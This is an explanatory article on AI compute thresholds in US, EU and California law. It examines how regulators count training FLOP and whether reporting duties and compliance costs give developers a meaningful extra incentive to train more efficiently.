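# Would reporting requirements or compute thresholds on AI training encourage more efficient training methods?

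## Training compute, efficiency and the rules that refer to them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model above which a legal duty applies. Since 2023 the US federal government, the European Union and California have written such thresholds into rules. A developer whose model exceeds a threshold may have to report to a government, publish a safety plan or assess what harm the model could do. Training methods keep improving, and a developer can often reach the same result with fewer arithmetic operations than a year earlier. Commentators disagree about whether the rules speed up this improvement by giving developers another reason to use less computation.

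The first rule to refer to training compute was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The next month, the law firm Morrison Foerster told its clients in *The AI Executive Order* that it expected some developers to build models and computing clusters "right below" the order's thresholds. The firm cited the chip maker Nvidia, which had responded to US export restrictions by designing a special line of chips that fell, for a time, just under the restricted performance. It thought the incentive to stay below the thresholds might be strongest for companies that did not want to share sensitive information with the government.

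Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (April 2024) that a threshold gives developers "yet another incentive" to use less compute. He contrasted this with US banking law, which treats banks differently according to the capital they hold. Banks generally want to grow, but compute is a cost that AI developers would try to reduce even without regulation. Ball saw this as an argument against thresholds. If the government raised the threshold to keep up with the largest models, smaller firms would soon reach the same capabilities while staying below it. If it left the threshold unchanged, much of the industry would end up above it as compute became cheaper.

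Morrison Foerster and Ball both predict lower compute use, but only Ball's prediction requires better training methods. A developer could fulfil Morrison Foerster's by planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and releasing a slightly worse model. Ball's two claims are also in tension, because the harder firms already work to cut compute to save money, the less a threshold can add.

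### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs while training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish FLOP from FLOP/s, which measures a processor's speed in operations per second. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, so running one at that speed for a week would total about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

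For language models there is a convenient approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (the pieces of words in the training text). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

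Training a small model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or four and a half days on a single A100 at full rated speed. Real training is slower, because no chip sustains its rated speed. Morrison Foerster gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Dividing that by six and by the number of parameters gives about 300 billion training tokens. That run would have had to be about 318 times larger to reach the order's threshold.

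The formula also explains why regulators like compute as a measure. Compute rises in proportion to both model size and the amount of data, so a single number reflects both, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. The European Commission gives this as a reason for using compute in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), but concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

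### Fewer operations, cheaper operations, better models

"Efficiency" has several meanings in this debate, and a compute threshold responds to only one of them.

A developer may find a way to train an equally good model with fewer operations. This lowers C, and a large enough reduction puts the model below the threshold.

A developer may instead pay less for each operation by buying faster chips or cheaper electricity. This lowers the cost of training but leaves C unchanged. Such savings tend to push developers over thresholds, because more of them can afford a large run. Ball illustrates this with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, writing that one rack of them has as much computing power as a building-sized government supercomputer unveiled in 2022.

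A developer that finds a more efficient method may also keep using the same number of operations to get a better model. Researchers describe this using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the capability a method yields per operation relative to some reference method. Suppose a company plans a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and its researchers double the efficiency of the method. The company can train the planned model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay below a threshold of 10²⁶, or it can use the full 1.2 × 10²⁶ and get a model that would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ under the old method. Because the same discovery allows either choice, a threshold might change how companies use their efficiency gains without changing how many they find. Or it might redirect research and produce gains nobody would otherwise have looked for. Economists call this second effect induced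 innovation, and only it would mean that the rule had encouraged more efficient methods in the full sense.

Not all of Ball's examples show a reduction in training compute. One that does is Sophia, an optimisation method whose promoters claimed it cut operations by up to 10%. He also cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth of the parameters. That comparison shows little about training compute, C, because the number of parameters, N, is only one factor in it, and a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. He also reports a rumour that OpenAI had shrunk the models it serves to customers by 80 to 90%, but this concerns the cost of answering users, not of training. Firms may still dislike paying for compute, as Ball argues, but the evidence that training compute is falling is thinner than his list suggests.

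Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, think they are fairly hard to circumvent. For a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer that uses less compute to stay below a threshold gets a less capable, and so less risky, model. This argument assumes that the algorithm stays the same, whereas Ball is talking about developers who change it. Heim and Koessler grant that better algorithms gradually weaken the link between a fixed compute threshold and a level of risk, but they regard this as ordinary progress in the field, not circumvention. They also report that training compute grew about fourfold a year from 2010, which suggests that frontier developers have mostly used efficiency gains to pursue more ambitious models.

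### The laws and orders

Executive Order 14110 set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions, which the Secretary was then to keep updating (Federal Register, 2023). Morrison Foerster, citing *Time*, reports a Biden administration official as saying that the threshold would not cover existing models but would probably cover the next generation. So no developer had yet crossed it, and every leading developer could still choose whether to train above or below it. The order did not last long enough to show which they would have chosen, because President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

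The European Union has two compute thresholds. The higher one, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model above this threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, is in the Commission's non-binding guidelines and helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. By the formula above, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

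Neither European compute threshold alone determines which rules apply. A system that only transcribes speech falls outside the general-purpose rules even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can fall under them. The Commission may also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk. Staying below a threshold makes a developer more likely to avoid the duties but doesn't guarantee it, which should weaken the incentive to stop just short.

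California's SB 53 returned to the American figure of 10²⁶. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises the law's duties, which fall mainly on what the statute calls "large frontier developers".

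The newest federal instrument, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, sets no compute threshold. It directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models perform in cyber operations and to use it to decide which are "covered frontier models". Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) adds that the National Security Agency makes the final decision. A developer that reaches the same cyber capability with a tenth of the compute would get the same result on such a test.

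| Rule | Threshold | Duty | Who receives the information | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ operations; over 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences; clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second | Report training plans, protection of the model's weights and results of safety tests; report the location and capacity of clusters | Federal government | Signed October 2023, rescinded January 2025 | Federal Register; Congressional Research Service |
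| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10²³ FLOP and able to generate language, images or video (indicative) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Companies building on the model; authorities on request; the public | In application since 2 August 2025 | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | Notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission | In application since 2 August 2025; threshold unchanged in the text of 27 July 2026 | European Commission; Heim and Koessler |
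| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, assessments of catastrophic risk | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | Signed 29 September 2025 | Orrick; AGORA |
| US Executive Order 14409 | None; classified cyber benchmarks | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Federal agencies | Signed 2 June 2026 | Congressional Research Service; Arnold & Porter |

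New York and Illinois have joined California, with the RAISE Act and SB 315 respectively. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes both states' frameworks as similar to California's SB 53 and inspired by it. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A model can exceed one jurisdiction's compute threshold but not another's. The German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by Austria's regulator that Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is almost four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and well under half of California's threshold. A company that sells in both places and wants to avoid both sets of duties has to stay below the lower threshold, which for a leading developer means giving up far more than the last few per cent of a training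 run.

The EU has so far kept its 10²⁵ threshold. Article 51 provides for the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission did raise its other figure to 10²³ before it took effect. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) gives the draft figure as 10²². The Commission explained that the examples used to support the lower figure were research models from universities and non-profits, which it thought unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

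Enforcement in Europe is recent too. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models dates from 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For most models on the market by then, developers made the training decisions before any fine was possible.

### Thresholds, disclosure and caps

Morrison Foerster's Nvidia comparison omits an important difference between export controls and reporting requirements. Export controls restricted sales of the faster chips to certain buyers, so a chip above the limit could be worth nothing to Nvidia for those customers. Executive Order 14110 let a company train a model of any size and sell it to anyone, provided it sent in its reports. The export rule worked like a compute cap, which forbids training above a given amount of compute. Under a cap, better methods are the only lawful way to build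 a more capable model, so the incentive to look for them could be very strong. None of the rules in the table is a cap. A clause in the 2026 order, quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, expressly rules out reading the order's framework as authority for mandatory licensing.

A threshold that triggers duties still allows larger training runs but adds a compliance burden to them. This burden includes staff time, delay, legal exposure and, as Morrison Foerster stressed, the disclosure of secrets that the company would rather keep. Economists call such a threshold a notch because the whole burden applies as soon as a run crosses it. Using less compute brings no relief if the run stays above the threshold. A developer far above or far below the threshold therefore has no regulatory reason to reduce its compute.

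If every developer had to publish its training compute, with no threshold, a developer that halved its compute would still have to report it. Any pressure to train more efficiently would have to come from the people who read the figure, such as customers, investors or competitors.

Real laws combine reporting requirements with compute thresholds. Executive Order 14110, for example, required disclosure from developers above a threshold. Ball wanted to stop using compute to trigger the regulation of models, but as an alternative he would have accepted reporting requirements at "frontier compute" levels, which also need a threshold. His disagreement is largely about how much the law should impose on developers that cross it.

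## Which efficiency methods lower the number the rules count

Some well-known ways of saving money on training don't change the number of operations counted, while others reduce it severalfold. A compute threshold rewards only the methods that lower the count, so the incentive depends heavily on how regulators count operations.

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that any training compute threshold puts "selective pressure" on the field towards techniques that need less compute. The study warns that this could discourage research into methods that need a lot of compute now but would be beneficial later. One example is model merging, which combines the parameters of separately trained models into one. The compute of the separate models adds up, but the merged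 model's capabilities don't rise in proportion, so a threshold makes merging less attractive. The argument is theoretical, but the Commission's rules do count the compute used to train the models being merged.

### What the Commission includes

The European Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, with an annex on how to count training compute. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

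For models without systemic risk, the annex counts only operations that contribute directly to updating the model's parameters as training compute. To check whether a model exceeds the higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer must use a broader figure, cumulative training compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Pre-training, the long first run on a large body of data, is usually the largest part. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, also counts.

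Compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material produced by another model or by an earlier version of the same one, also counts if the data are not publicly accessible. This includes compute used for data the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, but counts the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues had recommended excluding reusable synthetic data because a developer can use the same data to train many models, but they acknowledged that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

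The Commission's count leaves out safety testing and other diagnostic work, the training of reward models (which score another model's answers during training) and synthetic data that anyone can access. It also leaves out exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, reasoning that this research improves a model only through what people learn from it. A company can therefore run any number of experiments to find a method that needs fewer operations, and only the run that produces the final model adds to the count. If the Commission counted this research, a threshold would penalise the search for efficiency as well as the training itself.

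Later training by the same developer, even after release, counts toward the same model's total. California's SB 53 also counts later training, so work shifted from pre-training to fine-tuning still counts under either law.

Under the European rule, another company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently be large enough and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

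Later training can improve a model a good deal while adding little to its total training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, around 1% of pre-training. For Tülu 405B, from the research institute AllenAI, they estimate that a stage of training on human-style preferences took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the original training compute, yet the model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. For DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, they estimate a much larger share for fine-tuning, about 20%, but warn that this is a single reference point.

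### Two ways to estimate the total

A developer may estimate its compute from the hardware it used or from the design of the model. The hardware-based formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

In this formula, N is the number of chips, not the number of parameters. L is the duration of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the average fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Assuming a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates that the training used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

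The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For large dense language models, which use every parameter for every token, this reduces to the formula from the previous section, six times parameters times tokens. A small model can therefore have a higher count than a larger one if it is trained on many more tokens. In the Commission's examples, training a model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while training one with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

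Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from the two methods and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They proposed that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean. The Commission instead lets developers choose a method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. Some efficiency gains, such as a 10% saving in operations, would fall well within that margin.

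The Commission expects a developer to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. A more efficient method is therefore most useful for staying below the threshold if the developer already trusts it when planning the run. Some responses to a threshold change how compute is counted without making training more efficient.

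### Cheaper training and lower counts

The table applies the Commission's rules to the main ways of making training more efficient.

| Method | Lowers cost | Lowers counted operations |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | Yes, if preparing the data costs less than it saves | Yes, minus any operations spent generating private synthetic data |
| Better optimisers | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts | Yes | Yes |
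| Distillation | Yes, if a suitable larger model already exists | Yes, for the smaller model |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Yes | No |
| Higher hardware utilisation | Yes | No |
| Cheaper chips | Yes | No |
| Less recomputation to save memory | Yes, if the chips have enough memory | No |
| More computation at the time of use | Saves on training but adds to the cost of each answer | Yes, if it allows the developer to train with less compute |

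A "yes" in the last column means that a developer could reach the same capability with a lower count. The developer may prefer to keep the count the same and train a better model, as the previous section explained.

### Savings that leave the count unchanged

Utilisation is the simplest case. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data or for other calculations to finish, and Erben and colleagues report that language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak speed. Suppose a developer performs 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100s, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The run takes about 134 days at 20% utilisation and about 45 days at 60%. At the higher rate the developer pays for a third as much chip time, but C stays at 3.8 × 10²⁵ because the threefold rise in U cancels the fall in L.

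Low-precision arithmetic works in a similar way. Computers can store each number in a model with 32, 16 or 8 bits. Fewer bits mean less detail, but halving them typically doubles a chip's peak speed. In the hardware formula, H then doubles, L halves and the total is unchanged. The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends the same in its *Issue Brief* because it regards the total number of operations as the main driver of capability. Erben and colleagues add that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

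Extreme low precision is harder to classify. BitNet, a design that stores most parameters as single bits, replaces ordinary multiplication with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the usual formula could fall as low as 0.16 for such a model. They get this by dividing six by about 38, the factor by which energy use falls. But using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations, and a discount that large is hard to reconcile with the Commission's instruction to count all operations equally. BitNet's developers would get much less credit under a FLOP threshold than under one based on energy.

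Cheaper chips also don't change C. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At that rate, a budget that buys 10²⁵ FLOP today would buy about 1.8 × 10²⁵ in two years. The cost of a run at the threshold is less certain. Erben and colleagues put 10²⁵ FLOP at roughly $7 million, whereas the costs DeepSeek reports for its V3 model imply about $17 million for the same amount.

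A developer with enough memory to avoid recomputation performs fewer operations and saves money, but reports the same total. Developers often discard intermediate results during training to use less memory, then calculate them again when needed. The Commission excludes these repeated calculations from the count. The Frontier Model Forum does too, reasoning that they save memory without making the model more capable.

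### Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3

A mixture-of-experts model lowers the count by using only some of its parameters for each token. It contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. Developers and researchers therefore calculate the count from the active parameters, those used to process a token, instead of the total. Erben and colleagues recommend this for regulation, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does the same when comparing language models.

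Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the training budget in Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, which takes more computation as texts get longer. Erben and colleagues also did a fuller calculation that included attention and similar details, and got 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 6% more. At this scale, a method that only reduced the computation used for attention could not have lowered the count by much.

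DeepSeek-V3 comes from a Chinese company that trained under US limits on chip exports. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A dense model with all of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. By this estimate, DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the compute set by the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and the dense model would have used about six times that threshold. Both would have been below California's threshold of 10²⁶, so the choice of design would have made no difference under that rule.

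The hardware figures are consistent with this estimate. DeepSeek reports using 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens on H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. That comes to about 2.66 million chip-hours for all of pre-training. To complete 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, the chips had to average about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, roughly a third of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

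The 18-fold gap between DeepSeek-V3 and its imaginary dense counterpart overstates the gain in efficiency. A dense model with the same 671 billion parameters would probably have been more capable, since it would have used all of them on every token. The proper comparison is with a dense model of equal capability, which might be much smaller.

Two of DeepSeek's other savings cut the cost of training without lowering the count. The company did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which sped up training and reduced memory use, and it optimised its training software. It also trained the model to predict several upcoming tokens at a time, which it found improved test performance. A change like this could let a developer reach a given level of performance with fewer training tokens, and so with a lower count.

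### Data, optimisers and borrowed compute

Better data can reduce the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given level of performance. In its report on Llama 3, Meta credits the model's gains mainly to better and more varied data and to larger-scale training, rather than to changes in the model's design. Because Meta improved the data and increased the compute together, its results don't show how many operations better data alone would have saved.

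Meta also changed how it divided text into tokens. The average token in a sample of English text grew from 3.17 characters for Llama 2 to 3.94, so the same English text takes about a fifth fewer tokens. If the developer trained on no additional text, this would cut D, and therefore the count, by almost as much.

Gains on narrow tasks can be much larger. Erben and colleagues cite research in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning, after extra training on synthetic data. The extra training took about 2% of the original compute. But small models tuned this way appear less flexible across subjects than larger ones, so the result doesn't mean that a developer could replace a general-purpose model with a much smaller one. Under the Commission's rules, the developer of such a model would also have to count the compute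 used to generate the synthetic data, unless the data were publicly accessible.

Optimisers reduce the count more directly. An optimiser is the procedure that sets how far to adjust each parameter after the model processes a batch of data. With a better optimiser, the model improves more per batch, so it reaches the same quality after fewer tokens.

Distillation uses a large model, the teacher, to help train a smaller one, the student. The student can learn more from each token because the teacher supplies fuller information than the raw text, such as how likely each possible next word is. Google's Gemma 3 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, shows how much depends on what one includes. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on training families of language models, lists three figures for it:

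- 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training the model itself
- 2.46 × 10²⁴ with the teacher's calculations during that training
- 5.80 × 10²⁴ with the training of the teacher as well

The last step adds almost exactly as much compute as the same paper gives for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which the paper apparently treats as the teacher.

The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. It doesn't say whether to count the teacher's calculations during distillation, but its general rule is to count whatever contributes to capability, and Erben and colleagues recommend including them. The second figure is therefore probably the closest to the European count. All three figures are below 10²⁵, so the choice between them has no legal effect for this model. Distillation saves money for a developer that already has a suitable teacher. One that had to train the teacher first would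 use more than four times as much compute as the student's own training requires. The Commission also treats further development by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle and mentions distillation as a technique that blurs the line between models. A smaller version of a covered model may therefore still be subject to the obligations that apply to the original.

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. OpenAI's o1, for instance, works through a problem before answering. A smaller model that does this may match a larger one that answers at once, and would take fewer operations to train. Erben and colleagues regard computation at the time of use as outside the scope of a training threshold. The user or the company serving the model still pays for that computation with every answer, so total computation can rise while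 the counted part falls.

The same techniques do count when they form part of training. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. They would include the search in the total. A developer that trains a model this way would lower its count far more by reducing the compute used for search than by making the learning step more efficient.

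## How much a reporting threshold adds to the incentive to save compute

The size of the extra incentive Ball describes in Hyperdimensional depends on what a company loses by falling under the rule and what it would spend anyway on a training run near the threshold. A simple model of the developer's decision gives an upper limit on this incentive.

A developer chooses its training compute, C, to make the following as large as possible:

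V(A × C) − p × C − K (subtracting K only if C > T)

A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute, and V is the revenue a model with that much effective compute would bring in. The price of one operation is p. The threshold, T, is a notch, meaning that a developer who crosses it owes the entire compliance cost, K, at once.

The rule lowers the developer's best possible profit by some amount B(A) between zero and K. It can't raise that profit, because it only adds a cost, and it can't lower it by more than K, because the developer can always train the model it had planned and pay K.

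Now suppose researchers raise efficiency from A to a higher level, A′. The discovery is worth the increase in the developer's best profit, and the rule changes that worth by:

B(A) − B(A′)

Neither term can be less than zero or more than K, so the difference lies between −K and K for any V and a discovery of any size. If compliance costs $1 million, the rule can raise or lower the value of a discovery by at most $1 million for each model that uses it. A company that used the discovery in five models could gain up to $5 million, provided it owed K separately for each.

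### What compliance costs

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for collecting the reports that Executive Order 14110 required (Federal Register, 2024). A company planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations within six months would notify the Bureau each quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. The Bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

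Rinehart (2025) calculates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that if 15 companies had to report, each would spend 333 hours a year on it. At $100.61 an hour, which economists working for California have used as a lawyer's wage, that time would cost each company about $33,500. If only five companies had to report, the same total of about 5,000 hours would be 1,000 hours each, or about $100,000.

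Three trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the Bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also cites an estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company from the head of a crypto-payments firm, who had no obvious experience of training large models. He then asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. These estimates are weak evidence, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of what the Bureau would have asked. Still, even 1,140 hours at $395 an hour, the highest rate he mentions, would cost only about $450,000.

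Some companies would still have paid part of this cost if they had stayed below 10²⁶ operations. The proposed rule also required reports from anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, whatever they trained on it. A cluster of that size running at 40% of its peak speed would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the companies best equipped to cross the training threshold would often have been reporting already.

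For the EU, the most detailed estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society is a non-profit that was arguing for stricter rules, so a low figure suited its case. On the other hand, it assumed San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation that the developer would have to repeat. Its estimate for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has three parts:

- €362,500 for five extra employees working on internal evaluations for three months
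- about €101,000 for external evaluations
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system

That comes to about €0.8 million. The total rises to about €1.0 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and €1.4 million at 10²⁶, because The Future Society assumes that larger models take longer to evaluate. So K isn't quite constant, although the model treats it as fixed. But the extra €0.4 million between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ is only about half a per cent of the cost of the additional compute, so treating K as fixed makes little difference.

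These figures are for a European Parliament draft, which differs in places from the final Act. They also include the cost of documentation, which the Act requires for general-purpose models below 10²⁵ FLOP too. The two kinds of evaluation cost about €0.6 million at 10²⁵ FLOP, which is closer to the extra cost to a developer of crossing that threshold. Cybersecurity and incident reporting would add to that.

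*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites much higher estimates, in which the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs (up to $1.7 million on a $10 million run). The paper argues that high costs encourage companies to look for ways round the Act, while heavy fines encourage them to obey the letter of it. A developer that trains just below a threshold can avoid the requirements tied to it and still obey the letter of the Act.

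Some companies would pay less than these estimates because they already do the work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which covers model evaluation, security and risk management. According to the law firm Steptoe, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk, although the Commission makes the final decision.

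Published figures for California are a poorer match because they cover AI rules that apply to ordinary businesses. The state's economists estimated that these rules, issued under its consumer privacy law, would cost each business $6,768 for risk assessments and at most $32,810 for automated decisions, which is a lower bound at best. New York's RAISE Act is closer to California's SB 53. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used his chatbot method again and estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours of compliance work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The first year would cost between $108,000 and $283,000 at the lawyer's wage, or up to $1.1 million at $395 an hour. The bill he assessed required outside audits, which would raise the figure.

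K includes fines only to the extent that a developer expects to pay them. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, so a company that saw a one in ten chance of the maximum fine would add $100,000 to K. The June 2025 version of the New York bill would have fined developers 5 to 15% of their compute costs, or $5 million to $15 million on a $100 million run. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's leaders later agreed to lower the penalties. They also agreed to replace the bill's compute cost threshold with a $500 million revenue threshold, which a developer can't avoid by training with less compute.

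For paperwork and evaluations, $1 million is a reasonable round figure for K in Europe and is probably high for the American rules.

### What a run at the threshold costs

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the cost of a training run at each threshold. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips doing 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed and renting for $2 an hour. On those assumptions, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 3.47 million chip-hours and costs $6.9 million. He added 50% for bugs and failed attempts, which gave $10.4 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $104 million for 10²⁶.

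California's legislature seems to have had a similar price in mind. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million.

Other figures suggest that Clark's price is low. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, converts compute into dollars with the same kind of formula but uses the H100's 16-bit speed, which is half the speed Clark uses. With Clark's other assumptions, that gives about $21 million for 10²⁵ FLOP. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also reports that H100 rental prices rose 40% in 2026. Applied to Clark's $2 an hour, that rise would bring the $21 million to nearly $30 million.

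GPT-4's training run provides a check on the cost per FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a cost of $41 million from Epoch AI's database, and The Future Society estimates that the run used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Together these imply about $20 million per 10²⁵ FLOP. A run therefore costs roughly $10 million to $30 million at the European threshold and ten times as much at the American one. The examples below use the low ends of these ranges, $10 million and $100 million, which probably overstates the rule's effect.

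The Future Society concluded that compliance costs were negligible, at 0.42% of the investment in a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and 0.07% at 10²⁶. But its investment figure, €234 million at 10²⁵, included the full cost of buying the chips and other hardware and employing the staff for a year. A developer can reuse its chips for the next model, so when it decides whether to make a run smaller, it compares K with the cost of the operations it would save. A K of $1 million is about 10% of the cost of a run at 10²⁵ FLOP and about 1% at 10²⁶.

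### What developers do with a better method

Where a developer falls between −K and K depends on how it uses its efficiency gains.

A hypothetical company needs a model good enough for a particular product and would earn nothing extra from a better one. Its current method takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its researchers find a way to cut this by a fifth, to 9.6 × 10²⁵. The company saves $24 million on compute and, because the training run is now below the threshold, $1 million on compliance (K). The rule therefore adds K, or about 4%, to the value of the discovery. If the company had needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same discovery would have left it well above the threshold and the rule would have added nothing.

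At the European threshold, the same proportions give a saving of $2.4 million on compute, so a K of $1 million adds about 40%. The effect is largest for a company just above a threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, a company that needs 1.01 × 10²⁶ saves only about $1 million on compute by cutting 1%, and avoiding K doubles its saving. It has a strong reason to find that 1%, but not to look for the much larger improvements that change how the field trains models.

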